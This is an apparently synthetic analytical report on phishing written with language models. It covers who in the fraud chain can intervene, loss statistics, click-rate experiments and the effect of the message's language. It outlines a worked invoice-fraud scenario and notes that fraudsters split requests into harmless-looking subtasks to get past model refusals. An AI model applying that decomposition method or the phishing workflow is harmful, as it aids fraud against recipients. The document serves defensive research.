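# Phishing written by language models in different languages, and who should be responsible for stopping it

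## How a fraudulent message reaches a victim and who can stop it

Phishing is fraud in which an email, text or chat message tricks the recipient into clicking a link, giving up a password or sending money. The sender usually poses as a bank, a colleague or a delivery company. Generic phishing sends the same message to many people. Spear phishing tailors the message to one recipient, using facts such as their job title or the name of a supplier. Both used to need an author who wrote the recipient's language well. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write these messages in dozens of languages for almost nothing.

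In Estonia the effect became obvious in 2025, according to *A surge in scams costs Estonian people 29 million euros*, a review by the state's Information System Authority (RIA). Poor grammar or the use of Russian used to give fraudsters away, but they now work in fluent Estonian. People in Estonia lost three times as much to scams in 2025 as the year before. Phone scams also rose sharply that year, so better-written messages can explain only part of the increase.

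Several parties could stop a phishing fraud, from the company that runs the language model to the bank that makes the payment. Which of them should be obliged to act, and does that depend on the language of the message?

### From the request to the payment

In an invented example, a fraudster who speaks no Finnish wants to steal money from a machinery company in Tampere, Finland. The company lists its accounts staff on its website, and a press release names one of its suppliers. The fraudster asks a language model for a short Finnish email from that supplier about a corrected invoice, registers a web address one letter away from the supplier's, and puts a copy of the Microsoft 365 login page there. A clerk clicks the link in the email and types a password. The fraudster signs in to the clerk's mailbox and reads the genuine invoices. The fraudster then sends one of the clerk's colleagues a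 new invoice with a different bank account number, and the company pays it.

The model that writes the message could be a commercial chatbot or an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision.

| Step | Who could intervene | What that party can see | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding targets | Employer | The names, job titles and addresses it publishes | Who collects them, and why |
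| Writing the message | AI company | The request, the customer's earlier requests, payment details | Where the text goes next; with an open-weight model, nothing at all |
| Obtaining a domain or account to send from | Domain seller, hosting company | The name bought, the buyer's payment details, the page on the server | The email that will carry the link |
| Delivery | Email or messaging service | Sender, link, text, number of similar messages | Whether the recipient is expecting an invoice |
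| Reading, then a click or reply | Recipient | The message, and how this supplier normally behaves | Who really sent it |
| Stolen login | Employer, account provider | Time, place and device of the login | Whether the person signing in is the employee |
| Payment | Bank | Payer, receiving account, amount, timing | The messages that led to the payment |

The AI company comes early in the chain, but the requests it sees are ambiguous. In *SoK*, a review of 56 studies of model-written phishing, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) divide a phishing message into four parts: a pretext (the false identity or situation), an inducement (the action wanted), persuasive cues such as a deadline, and a means of taking that action, typically a link. Only the link has to be malicious. An honest bookkeeper could have written the rest of the Tampere email, or asked a model to write it. Fraudsters can also make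 their requests more ambiguous on purpose by splitting the job into subtasks that each look harmless, one of the methods Chen and colleagues catalogue.

Domain sellers and hosting companies can take a fake site down, but the fraudster can put up another. The internet security company Akamai found that the average phishing campaign lasted 48.3 days in the last quarter of 2025 and 22 days in the second quarter of 2026 (Lagonsin, 2026, *Scams overtake phishing as attacks grow shorter-lived*). Replacement sites sometimes appeared within hours of a takedown. These figures cover only one company's detections, and shorter campaigns are not necessarily an improvement, since Akamai also saw attackers switching sites more quickly.

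An email service has the fullest view of the message itself. It can use sender authentication, which checks that a message comes from the domain it names. The Tampere email would pass because the fraudster owns the lookalike domain. A message from a hijacked account would also pass, and a successful phishing message can give a fraudster such an account. Finland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-FI, 2025) received reports of 117 compromised Microsoft 365 accounts in September 2025 and 120 in October, and warned that criminals use such accounts to send more phishing messages and commit invoice fraud.

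Once the clerk has typed the password, the employer's best evidence is its login records, but someone has to check them. NCSC-FI's *Cyber weather, January* (2026) describes these account breaches as difficult to detect without active monitoring and log analysis. Automatic alerts also miss some attacks. In device code phishing, the victim enters a code on Microsoft's genuine page, which signs in the attacker's device. NCSC-FI has reported an AI-assisted campaign of this type that Microsoft's traditional phishing alerts do not detect.

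The bank comes last in the chain and normally never sees the email, but it can still stop many scams. The Finnish bank OP Pohjola says it stops about 70% of scams before any payment attempt, mostly by catching the criminal trying to get into the online bank (Demokraatti's *Pankki*, 2026). It stops just under half of the rest, so out of 100 scams, about 30 reach a payment attempt and about 16 succeed. These are the bank's own figures, and they cover only the scams it knows about.

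OP Pohjola's strongest defence would not help the company in Tampere, because nobody breaks into its online bank. The company's own staff are deceived into making the transfer, which is known as authorised payment fraud. Finance Finland, the Finnish financial industry's association, found that customers transferred the money voluntarily in up to 60% of fraud cases in 2025. In such cases, banks have to look for signs other than a break-in. For example, OP Pohjola's app now shows a warning when a customer makes a payment during a phone call.

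Language matters much more at some of these steps than at others. A model deciding whether to refuse, a filter scoring the text and a clerk judging the tone all have to interpret Finnish sentences. The age of a domain, the location of a login and the number of a receiving account do not depend on the language of the message. If the safeguards that rely on text are much weaker in Finnish than in English, that is a reason to give more responsibility to parties that have other evidence. If they work about equally well in both languages, the language of the message should matter little in deciding who should act.

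### What a language model changes

Before chatbots, fraudsters often used machine translation to write to Finns, and the results tended to be clumsy. NCSC-FI (2025) says criminals can now use AI to refine a translated message until it sounds convincing. Niko Saxholm, head of security and loss prevention at Finance Finland, goes further and says that AI lets criminals mass-produce phishing messages in fluent Finnish. Neither source says how many fraudulent messages were written by a model.

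Fluent machine translation saves the fraudster the price of a translator for each message. The savings on tailoring are larger, because a person would have to research and write each spear phishing email separately, while a model can produce a different one for every name on a list. Conversation probably changes most. If the clerk in Tampere writes back to ask why the invoice needed correcting, a fraudster without a model needs a Finnish speaker on hand within minutes. A model can write that reply, and the next twenty, for almost nothing. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes this pattern in investment fraud, where AI lets scammers quickly generate thousands of conversations that look different to each prospective victim.

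None of this applies equally to every language. A low-resource language has little digital text on which to train models and filters, even if it has many speakers. isiZulu has more than twice as many native speakers as Finnish but far less text online. In *What scammers still can't fake in isiZulu*, Gibson (2026) expects the next scam message to reach a South African phone to be correctly spelled, carry the bank's real logo, and almost certainly be in English. This is a journalist's observation, not a survey. Models may still write isiZulu badly, or fraudsters may have no reason to use it because, as Gibson notes, English is not in itself a warning sign in South Africa.

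### Opened, clicked, password entered, money lost

The measured success of a phishing message depends on which of the recipient's actions is counted. The loosest measure is whether the recipient opened the message, which senders usually track with a tiny remote image that many mail programs block or load automatically. A stricter measure is the click rate, the share of recipients who clicked the link or of delivered messages that led to a click. Experiments on model-written phishing mostly report click rates, because researchers can record a click without harming anyone. Entering a password is closer to harm than clicking, but the harm itself is lost money, which no ethical experiment can measure directly.

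A click rate is one factor in a longer product:

expected loss = messages sent × P(delivered) × P(click, if delivered) × P(password entered, if clicked) × P(theft, if password entered) × average amount stolen

Doubling the click rate doubles the expected loss only if every later factor stays the same, which it may not. People who click only because a message is better written might be warier when a page asks for a password. A bank that stops half of all fraudulent payments, however, would also stop half of the additional ones if they look like the others.

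A Finnish police case suggests how few phishing messages lead to theft. In the summer of 2025, more than 90,000 Finns received messages in the name of the payment app MobilePay, with links to fake pages that collected the details criminals needed to take over people's means of payment. Demokraatti's *Yli 90 000 suomalaista sai huijausviestejä MobilePayn nimissä* (2026) gives the police's count of victims as 17, or roughly one for every 5,300 recipients, though some victims may never have come forward. If one recipient in a hundred had clicked, there would have been about 900 clicks for 17 known thefts.

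A message that almost nobody falls for can still be very profitable if the right person does. In 2025, the FBI received 191,561 complaints of phishing and spoofing, more than for any other crime, with losses of $215.8 million, or about $1,100 per complaint. Business email compromise is the FBI's category for scams like the one in Tampere, in which criminals hijack accounts or impersonate others to get transfers from people who regularly make them. The FBI received 24,768 complaints of this kind, with losses of $3.05 billion, or about $123,000 per complaint.

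### What the official loss figures count

The fullest figures for Finland come from the banks. Finance Finland counted €148 million in attempted digital fraud in 2025, of which banks blocked or recovered €75.5 million and customers lost €72.5 million. The first half of 2026 looks similar. *Pankit saivat torjuttua yli puolet huijausyrityksistä alkuvuoden aikana* (Isokivi, 2026) reports €60 million in attempted fraud, of which €31.7 million was blocked or recovered.

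Phishing accounted for €53.1 million of the 2025 attempts and almost 17,000 of the people targeted. The association reports a 76% success rate for the banks against phishing, which is the share of these people whose money the banks saved (about 13,000). In euros, the banks saved 59% (€31.2 million), so the cases they missed were larger on average than the ones they caught.

Official totals for losses in Finland in 2024 differ. Finance Finland reported €62.9 million, while FIN-FSA (2025), the Finnish financial supervisor, reported over €100 million for fraud and payment instrument crimes, probably because its figure covers a wider range of offences. Neither total can include losses that victims kept quiet about, and Finance Finland says that keeping quiet is especially common in romance and investment scams.

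The FBI labelled 22,364 of the complaints it received in 2025 as AI-related. These accounted for $893 million of the $20.9 billion in losses reported that year, a little over 4%. Most of the $893 million was investment fraud, at $632 million. Business email compromise made up $30.3 million, and phishing and spoofing $10.3 million.

The label on these amounts means only that the complaint refers to artificial intelligence. A complaint from someone who suspected a cloned voice on the phone would qualify, so Chen and colleagues claim more than the label supports when they cite the $10.3 million as losses from phishing involving language models. The figure probably misses far more losses than it wrongly includes. A victim deceived by a well-written email has no reason to mention AI, and the FBI notes that many victims of investment scams do not realise how far AI may be involved. The bureau also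 gives each complaint a single crime type, so if a phishing email leads to a stolen login and then to a false invoice, the loss may well appear under business email compromise instead of phishing.

The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, has tried to correct for unreported crime. *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (beSpacific, 2026) summarises the group's estimate that Americans lost $148.2 billion in 2025, including $6.3 billion to AI-enabled fraud. Both numbers are about 7.1 times the FBI's, as is the group's estimate for fraud involving cryptocurrency, so the group seems to have multiplied all three FBI figures by the same number. If so, the $6.3 billion allows for victims who never complained to the FBI but adds no new evidence about how often fraudsters use AI.

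Neither the FBI nor Finance Finland breaks down its published losses by the language of the message. At present, only experiments can show whether a fluent Finnish email deceives more people than a clumsy Finnish one or a well-written English one.

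## How often people fall for phishing written by language models

The most direct way to measure how often people fall for phishing written by language models is to send simulated phishing to people who do not know which message is the test, and count the clicks. Many researchers ask people about the messages instead. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) reports how suspicious people found model-written emails, because testing such emails on their actual targets "raises substantial ethical concerns". *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) reports what people said they would do with such emails. People rating an email for a researcher are already paying attention to it, unlike people working through a full inbox, so the better estimates come from a handful of field experiments.

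### A trial on the staff of a German university

The largest test of automated spear phishing took place at the Technical University of Braunschweig. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, built a system that needs only an email address. It searches the web for the address, and one model extracts what the first five results reveal about the owner. A second model condenses this into a profile. A third picks an invented sender who suits the profile and writes an email with a link, typically a conference invitation, a seminar announcement or an offer to collaborate.

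All of these models were small enough to run on a single graphics card. Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters read the web pages, DeepSeek-R1 with 14 billion wrote the profiles, and Phi-4, also with 14 billion, wrote the emails. The team chose such models to imitate a fraudster who avoids commercial services, and the university's privacy rules also favored this choice.

The search found public information about 4,010 of the 7,741 employees. Of these, 3,310 got spear phishing emails written by a model. Another 100 got emails that a senior security researcher wrote from the same kind of web search, spending seven minutes on each. The remaining 600 got one of two generic emails, as did the 3,731 employees without public information. One was an invitation to a staff survey, written by GPT-4o, and the other was a human-written request to change the password for the university's file-sharing service.

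The published click rates are 10.0% for model-written spear phishing, 3.7% for the model-written generic email and 4.1% for the human-written one. The researcher's 100 emails had a much higher rate of 24.2%, from 24 clicks on 99 delivered emails. The 95% confidence interval (the range of underlying rates that fit the data reasonably well) runs from 17% to 33%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the lead over the model. But one person wrote all 100 emails, and another writer might have done better or worse.

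### Does personalisation triple the click rate?

Czybik and colleagues conclude that model-written spear phishing "almost triples the click rate" of generic phishing. *AI Goes Phishing*, the announcement from their institute, BIFOLD, gives a factor of three in the headline and 2.4 in the text. The paper's figure of 2.74 also counts the researcher's 100 emails as spear phishing, which raises it slightly.

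The published rates also use different denominators. The 10.0% rate for spear phishing is clicks per email sent (330 of 3,310), while the rates for the generic emails are clicks per email delivered. Per email delivered, the spear phishing rate is 10.4%, which is only slightly higher. The choice of recipients makes a much larger difference.

The system can only tailor emails to people it finds public information about, so everyone who got spear phishing had such information available. In contrast, 85% of the delivered generic emails went to people with none. Among people who got generic emails, those with public information also clicked more often, at 5.9% against 3.6%. Some people without public information may hardly use their addresses, since more of the emails sent to them failed to arrive.

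The appendix to the paper gives the counts needed for a fairer comparison. The rates here are per delivered email, with the two generic emails added together:

| Public information about the recipient | Model-written spear phishing | Generic phishing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 136 of 1,073 (12.7%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 2.3 |
| Medium | 128 of 1,062 (12.1%) | 12 of 181 (6.6%) | 1.8 |
| Much | 66 of 1,042 (6.3%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 1.2 |
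| All with public information | 330 of 3,177 (10.4%) | 32 of 547 (5.9%) | 1.8 |
| None | Not sent | 112 of 3,106 (3.6%) | – |

Among comparable people, spear phishing got about 1.8 times as many clicks as generic phishing. The control groups are small, with only 32 clicks in total, and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 1.25 to 2.5. The ratio is 2.1 when the comparison is limited to the human-written password email, and 1.5 when it is limited to the model-written survey invitation. The interval for the second ratio runs from 0.96 to 2.4, so these data cannot quite rule out that the tailored emails had no advantage over the survey invitation.

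Even the factor of 1.8 may not be due to the personal facts. The spear phishing emails offered something attractive to an academic, while the generic ones asked for a new password or two minutes for a survey. The topic of a phishing email greatly affects how many people click. Braun, Hörnemann and colleagues (2025), in *Different Seas, Different Phishes*, analysed 68,742 simulated phishing emails that a security company had prepared by hand and delivered to staff at 36 organisations, mostly in German-speaking countries. Emails about a compromised account got clicks from 3% of recipients, and emails about a limited offer got clicks from 12%. Czybik and colleagues would have needed to test an untailored conference invitation as well to isolate the effect of tailoring. The distinction matters little to a fraudster, because a model that knows the recipient's job can choose a topic to match.

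The people with the most public information clicked on spear phishing only half as often as the other two groups, although the model had more information about them to use. Czybik and colleagues suggest that their models paraphrased long profiles more freely, so fewer concrete details reached the email. Their measurements support this only weakly, since the median share of profile words that reappeared in the email was 17% for this group and 18% for the other two. Perhaps people with long public profiles receive many invitations of this kind and have learned to ignore them.

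The factor of 1.8 between the generic and spear phishing click rates matters most when a fraudster has only a few useful targets, as in the accounts office of the company in Tampere. If ten people each receive one email and decide independently, the chance that at least one clicks is about 45% at the generic rate and 67% at the spear phishing rate. With fifty people, the chances are 95% and over 99%, so a large employer has to expect a click either way.

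### Small trials with volunteers

*Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher rates. The researchers recruited 101 people through flyers and mailing lists at universities, offering a $5 gift card or a donation. The volunteers gave their affiliation and field of study and agreed to receive "targeted marketing emails". An automated tool then used GPT-4o to search the web for each person, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the email.

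The control group received a lightly adapted spam email about a research workshop, and 3 of 26 people clicked (12%, 95% confidence interval 4% to 29%). Emails written by human experts got clicks from 13 of 24 people (54%, interval 35% to 72%), and fully automated emails got clicks from 14 of 26 (54%, interval 35% to 71%). In the last group, two of the researchers could correct the model's work before sending, and 14 of 25 people clicked (56%, interval 37% to 73%).

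The automated emails clearly got more clicks than the spam, but it is much less certain that they did as well as the experts' emails. The groups were so small that the true difference between the automated and expert click rates could be more than 25 percentage points in either direction. A formatting error also turned a large block of text into a link in 11 of the 24 expert emails. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with 5 of the 13 who got the email as intended, though that difference could easily be chance.

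Unlike the researcher in Braunschweig, who tailored each message to its recipient, the experts wrote a single email about an interdisciplinary research project with an application deadline, and sent it to the whole group with each recipient's name added. This did as well as a separate email for each person, which suggests that a well-chosen topic can account for most of an email's success when the targets have a lot in common. The difference in tailoring may also explain why the human writer did better than the language model in Braunschweig, while the experts only matched it here.

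Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, tested 108 older volunteers from a retirement community and a computer club in California. Each person received one to three model-written emails over a few days, 268 in all. Twelve people clicked, which is 11% of participants (interval 6% to 18%), or 4.5% when counted per email. The study had no human-written or generic emails for comparison, so it cannot show whether model-written phishing gets more clicks than other phishing.

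In that trial, 91 emails from Meta's model got 8 clicks and 83 from xAI's Grok got 3, while 40 from DeepSeek and 33 from OpenAI's GPT got none. These results are not a sound basis for ranking the models, because a true click rate of 8% would still produce no clicks in 40 emails about once in 28 attempts, and the emails also differed in topic. In the interviews, an 85-year-old retired doctor who had clicked said that he had recently almost lost money to a real phishing scam, and that his bank had declined the transaction.

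### Simulations inside organisations

Some employers that run phishing exercises have let researchers add model-written emails, which makes it possible to test thousands of people without recruiting volunteers. *Large Language Model Lateral Spear Phishing* (Galiopoulos, Bethany and colleagues, 2024) reports an 11-month test at a university with about 9,000 employees. Lateral phishing comes from inside the organisation, usually from a hijacked account, so the emails could pose as messages from a supervisor. The model-written emails were about as effective as human-written ones. In one of the experiments, about 10% of recipients entered their password.

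That 10% is more serious than the 10% in Braunschweig, where the researchers counted only clicks. Stolen passwords had already led to a real lateral attack at the American university in 2023. The attackers hijacked seven accounts to try to divert payments abroad, and the clean-up took more than 2,000 hours of staff time.

Braun and colleagues found that, in the campaigns that led to a login page, 43% of people who clicked also submitted data. If the same share applied to the American university, a 10% rate of entering a password would mean that about 23% clicked, although the two settings may well differ.

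In the same campaigns, 50% of people who clicked on spear phishing went on to submit data, compared with 33% of those who clicked on a generic email. Spear phishing got 2.3 times as many clicks per email and therefore 3.4 times as many submissions. These figures do not suggest that people who fall for a better message become warier at the next step. However, the emails were human-made and the organisations chose their own campaigns, so this is not a controlled comparison.

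Weinz and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of emerging phishing threats*, tested ordinary, QR-code and model-written phishing on employees of three organisations. Czybik and colleagues list the study with 36,699 participants, the most in their review. They report click rates above 30%, particularly in smaller companies, and say that the model-written emails did better than traditional ones in some cases. This experiment and the one by Galiopoulos and colleagues used fixed templates. They show that a model can replace the person who writes the template, but not how much more effective its emails would be if it tailored them to each recipient.

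### Longer conversations and phone calls

Many of the most costly scams begin with weeks of friendly conversation, which email experiments don't test. In romance-baiting, the fraudster builds a friendship or romance by text message and then steers the victim towards a fake investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) simulated the trust-building stage in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*. For seven days, 22 people chatted on WhatsApp with two partners they believed were human. One was a trained member of university staff, and the other was a system built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

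Besides passing messages to a model, the system kept summaries of earlier days, split long replies into short messages, added small typing errors, waited before answering and went offline at night. If a participant stopped replying, it could send a friendly message to restart the conversation.

On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The model succeeded with 46% of participants and the humans with 18%. Participants also scored the model higher on standard scales of trust, and one described it as "a very good listener".

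The gap in compliance is about six people, and the human partner recommended a puzzle game while the model recommended a productivity tool. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out. The human partners had six hours of training, much less practice than a professional scammer has, and the study required participants to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner. The experiment therefore shows that a model can keep up a false identity for a week with people who have agreed to talk to it, but it did not measure how many strangers would answer the first message or how many would hand over money.

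Phone calls have produced higher rates still. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) describes ViKing, a system that phones people and holds a spoken conversation to extract sensitive information. It succeeded with 52% of the volunteers. The rate was 77% among those who had heard nothing about the risks of disclosing information and 33% among those who had received the strongest warning. These volunteers had agreed to take part, and many people would never pick up a real scam call.

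### The experiments side by side

| Experiment | People | Model or system | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czybik and colleagues | 7,741 university staff, warned in advance | Llama 3.2, DeepSeek-R1, Phi-4; GPT-4o for the generic email | Generic emails; human-written spear phishing | Clicks per delivered email: model spear phishing 10.4%, generic 3.7% and 4.1%, human spear phishing 24.2% |
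| Heiding and colleagues | 101 university volunteers | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Adapted spam; human experts | Clicks per person: automated 54%, with human help 56%, experts 54%, spam 12% |
| Heiding and Lermen | 108 older volunteers | Models from Meta, xAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and OpenAI | None | 11% of people clicked; 4.5% of emails got a click |
| Galiopoulos and colleagues | About 9,000 university staff | Model-written templates posing as internal email | Human-written templates | Similar success; about 10% entered a password in one experiment |
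| Weinz and colleagues | 36,699 people in three organisations | Model-written templates | Ordinary and QR-code phishing | Clicks above 30% in some companies |
| Gressel and colleagues | 22 volunteers, seven days of chat | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o | Trained human partners | Installed an app: 46% for the model, 18% for the humans |
| *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* | Volunteers, by phone | ViKing, built on off-the-shelf AI services | Different levels of warning | Disclosed information: 52% overall, 33% to 77% depending on the warning |

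The named models are now several generations old, and the ones used in Braunschweig were small even for their time. Czybik and colleagues briefly tried ChatGPT on a few consenting people and got better profiles than their own models had written. For that reason, they treat their 10% as a lower bound on what better models might achieve. They treat the human writer's 24% as an upper bound. A researcher who spends seven minutes on each target is hard to beat, but nothing prevents a model from doing better, so the upper bound is doubtful.

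Newer models seem to have become better at phishing. In an earlier experiment by Heiding's group with 112 participants, emails by GPT-4 reached click rates of up to 44%, and the best human-written ones up to 79%. A year or so later, Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the experts. However, the two experiments used different emails and different people, so part of the change may not be due to the models. Heiding and colleagues also judged that 71% of their automated emails needed no correction, up from 25% in 2023. The 2023 percentages are all multiples of 25, which suggests that they are based on very few emails.

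### Why 54% and 10% can both be right

The two main experiments on spear phishing lead to very different estimates of a company's risk. Most of the difference probably comes from who received the emails and what those people had been told.

Heiding and colleagues emailed volunteers who had signed up to receive targeted emails and had described their field of study, so they more or less expected an email about an opportunity in that field. In Braunschweig, the exercise covered all staff, and nobody could opt out. A week before the first email, the university announced phishing training, sent out material on spotting fakes and told people to delete anything suspicious. The phone experiment suggests how much difference a warning can make.

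The volunteers also clicked more often on generic phishing emails (12%, against about 4% in Braunschweig), as expected if they were simply readier to click. The click rate for automated spear phishing was 4.7 times the rate for generic phishing among the volunteers, and 1.8 times among comparable staff in Braunschweig. The first ratio is based on three clicks in the control group, and its confidence interval runs from about 1.5 to 14. This overlaps with the interval for Braunschweig, so tailoring an email may have raised the click rate by the same factor in both experiments.

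Filters contributed little to the gap, because the emails in both experiments reached the inbox. The university in Braunschweig exempted the test emails from its spam filter. Heiding and colleagues left ordinary filters in place, but they rewrote or dropped control emails that the filters blocked during pilot tests. Both click rates therefore apply only to delivered emails, and a real campaign would lose some emails before delivery.

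Even within a single dataset, the result can depend on whether click rates are averaged over emails or over campaigns. Braun and colleagues found that 7% of generic emails and 10% of spear phishing emails led to a click, a ratio of 1.4. When they gave every campaign equal weight, the averages were 7% and 18%, a ratio of 2.5, evidently because smaller spear phishing campaigns had higher click rates.

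For an ordinary workplace, 10% is the better starting estimate because it comes from thousands of employees rather than 26 volunteers. It also matches the rate Braun and colleagues found for human-made spear phishing among employees who mostly had no warning. The rate can be higher, however, as Weinz and colleagues found rates above 30% in some of the companies they tested.

### What a message costs

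Model-written spear phishing is cheap in every experiment that priced it. In Braunschweig, 4,010 tailored emails cost about $120, or $0.03 each, with $20 spent on web searches and $100 on renting a graphics card for some 50 hours. Heiding and colleagues paid about $0.04 per email for commercial models. They add $0.01 per email for web domains, since spam filters tend to block a domain after it has sent about 100 messages.

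The human writer in Braunschweig got more than twice as many clicks per email as the model, but took seven minutes to write each email. At $2.25 an hour, which Heiding and colleagues use as the global average wage, seven minutes cost $0.26, or about $1.10 per click, compared with about $0.30 per click for the model. At American wages, a click on a human-written email would cost about $17. A fraudster might still write by hand to one very valuable target, but not to a list of thousands.

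Whether the scheme makes money depends on what happens after the click. Heiding and colleagues estimate the profit on each email by using a shorter version of the expected-loss formula and subtracting the cost of the email. In this version, a single conversion rate covers every step between the click and the theft. They assume $136 per successful theft. No good data exist on how many clicks lead to a theft, so they use the rates at which visitors to commercial websites become customers, which are 0.6%, 2.35% or 7.9%. With a click rate of 54% and the middle conversion rate, an email brings in about $1.72 and costs about $0.09, including a minute of the fraudster's time. They estimate that developing the tool costs $16,120, which the fraudster would recover after about 9,900 emails.

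This result is sensitive to the click rate. If 10% of recipients click, as in Braunschweig, and nothing else changes, the fraudster needs about 69,000 emails to break even. With the highest of the three conversion rates, the number is about 16,000. With the lowest, each email costs slightly more than it earns, so the fraudster never recovers the investment. The claim by Heiding and colleagues that automation raises profits by up to 50 times therefore depends on volunteers' behaviour as well as on a guess about conversion. However, $136 is a modest sum for a theft, and a single diverted invoice would pay for the tool several times over.

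The costs are different for long conversations, because the system has to call a model for every reply over days or weeks. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in romance-baiting operations, most of them trafficking survivors. From late 2024 onwards, they asked 34 of the interviewees about AI, and all 34 said they had used ChatGPT every day for tasks such as polishing messages and drafting replies. None described a scam that ran from beginning to end without human workers. The interviewees said the main obstacle to full automation was that forced labour still cost less than paying for a model.

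## How the language of a message changes its success

The experiments described so far compared authors, topics and degrees of tailoring, but not languages. A fraudster who targets the company in Tampere can write in English, which the accounts staff probably read well enough, or in Finnish, which they speak all day. A model can write the Finnish version almost for free, and how much the fraudster gains from it depends on how many more people click on it than on the English one.

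### A trial with government employees in Melanesia

The clearest measurement comes from a trial that Spero, Seow and colleagues ran with the IT department of a Melanesian country's national government, described in *Language as Lure* (2025). Each month for four months, 2,000 employees who were competent in both English and the local language received a simulated phishing email in one of the two. The researchers recorded who opened the email and who clicked the link, which led to a page that explained the exercise and asked for feedback.

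The team wrote four emails and sent each in both languages:

| Email | What it said | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AiiExpress | An order is on its way; click if it is not yours | Fewer clicks than the personal requests |
| Jet Pacific | A fictional airline offers return trips from $89 | Fewer clicks than the personal requests |
| Budget | "Sione" asks the recipient to check an updated budget | The local-language version was one of the two riskiest emails |
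| Church | Someone asks the recipient to review a church agenda before Sunday's meeting | Local language: over 30% clicked. English: less than half that rate |

The figures for the church email come from the University of Auckland's *How email phishing scams can exploit Pacific culture* (2025). Four rounds of 2,000 emails would be about 1,000 for each of the eight versions if the researchers divided them evenly. With groups of that size, chance could easily produce a gap of 3 or 4 percentage points, but not one of 15.

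The doubling applies to the most successful of the eight versions, so it is not the general effect of translating a phishing email. Spero and colleagues report an advantage for the local language only when the email contained a personal request for help. Even so, changing the language of one sentence made at least as much difference in this study as the whole system for researching and tailoring emails made in Braunschweig (a factor of about 1.8).

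The church email is also so short that any speaker of the language could have written it in seconds. The trial therefore measured how much using the language helps a fraudster, and a model matters only because it lets people who do not speak the language write in it.

### Why people may trust their own language more

Spero and colleagues suggest several causes, including the foreign-language effect, an idea from cognitive psychology. People tend to react more emotionally in their first language and to think in a more detached, analytical way in a second. Giovanni Russello, who led the team, says in PMN News' *Church-linked phishing emails in Pacific languages have high success rates* that thinking in the local language brings up a person's cultural background, including how they grew up and dealt with their elders.

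Group loyalty could have the same result. People in the country feel obliged to help others from the same language or cultural group. Russello and Spero translate this concept as "one talk" in the University of Auckland's *Phishers target community-minded Pasifika with AI ‘help scams’* (2025). An email in the national language may make its sender look like a member of the group, and the church email asked for the kind of small favour that members do for one another.

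Many participants said they trusted emails in their own language because they assumed scammers would not use it. One had clicked because the email was in "correct" national language and so seemed to come from a relative or friend. Others assumed the government's email system would block anything dangerous.

The same requests went out in both languages to people who read both, so a better story in one language or an inability to read English cannot explain the gap. The proposed causes are much harder to tell apart, because they all predict more clicks on a request for help in the local language. The company emails help a little, because someone who believes that fraudsters never write in the local language should trust a delivery notice in it too, whereas the obligation to help applies only when a person asks. But a delivery company that writes in the local language might look odd, which would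 cancel out some of the extra trust. There were also only two emails of each kind, and they differed in much more than whether the apparent sender was a person or a company.

The participants explained their clicks just after learning that the messages were fake, so some may have said they wanted to help because that was more comfortable than admitting they weren't paying attention.

It would be useful to know which cause matters most, because some will last longer than others. The belief that fraudsters do not write in a particular language was reasonable when few of them could. It should weaken as people see more scams in that language, and a warning from an employer might weaken it sooner. The obligation to help relatives and neighbours will not disappear so easily, and few people would want it to. An experimenter could separate the two by telling half of the recipients in advance that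 fraudsters now write in their language, and by giving half of the emails a sender who is clearly an outsider.

Outsiders can still persuade people who are loyal to their own group. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, had 403 American adults debate with GPT-4o, introducing it as either an American or a Chinese chatbot. People had less human-like trust in the "Chinese" chatbot before the conversation, but it changed their opinions just as much. However, a debate gives people arguments that they can judge on their merits, while the church email contains no argument, so the recipient has little to go on except who seems to be asking.

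### When a second language protects

A master's thesis from the University of Jyväskylä in Finland suggests that the Melanesian result extends beyond small societies with strong duties of mutual help. In *Phishing susceptibility rate for multinational organizations*, Purhonen (2023) studied a company whose security staff already suspected, from their own training exercises, that some languages worked better than others. Employees who were not native English speakers received five simulated phishing emails in either English or their local language. The local-language emails succeeded more often. Employees of a multinational have no "one talk" obligation to a stranger who sends them a link, so there must also be a more ordinary reason why phishing in the local language works better.

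A likely explanation is that reading a foreign language takes effort. Hasegawa and colleagues (2021), in *Why They Ignore English Emails*, surveyed 862 people in Germany, South Korea and Japan who were not native English speakers. The respondents, especially those who lacked confidence in their English, were more likely to ignore an email without inspecting it if it was in English than if it was in their own language. The Germans and South Koreans also said that they generally followed the instructions in native-language emails without looking at them carefully. The survey relied on people's accounts of their own habits and did not count clicks. But the pattern fits what Purhonen found, and it does not require anyone to be good at spotting fraud, because people can't be deceived by an email they don't read.

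In *Linguistic Hooks*, Menon, Vinayaga-Sureshkanth and colleagues (2026) sent phishing emails to 19 African refugees who had recently settled in the United States, 142 African students and 184 American-born students. None of the refugees interacted with the emails, but some students in both groups disclosed personal data, although the students had far better English and digital skills. Menon and colleagues conclude that limited English may have protected the refugees.

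That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. With 19 people, a true response rate of 17% could still produce no responses. The refugees were also uncomfortable with computers and did not check their email every day, so many might have missed a message in any language. Many refugees in the programme came from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and the team had interpreters who spoke Kiswahili and French. Sending half the group the same email in Kiswahili would have tested whether English protected them. Menon and colleagues also warn that refugees may hand over personal documents to people they have come to trust through workshops. A fraudster who could hold a friendly conversation in Kiswahili might build the same trust.

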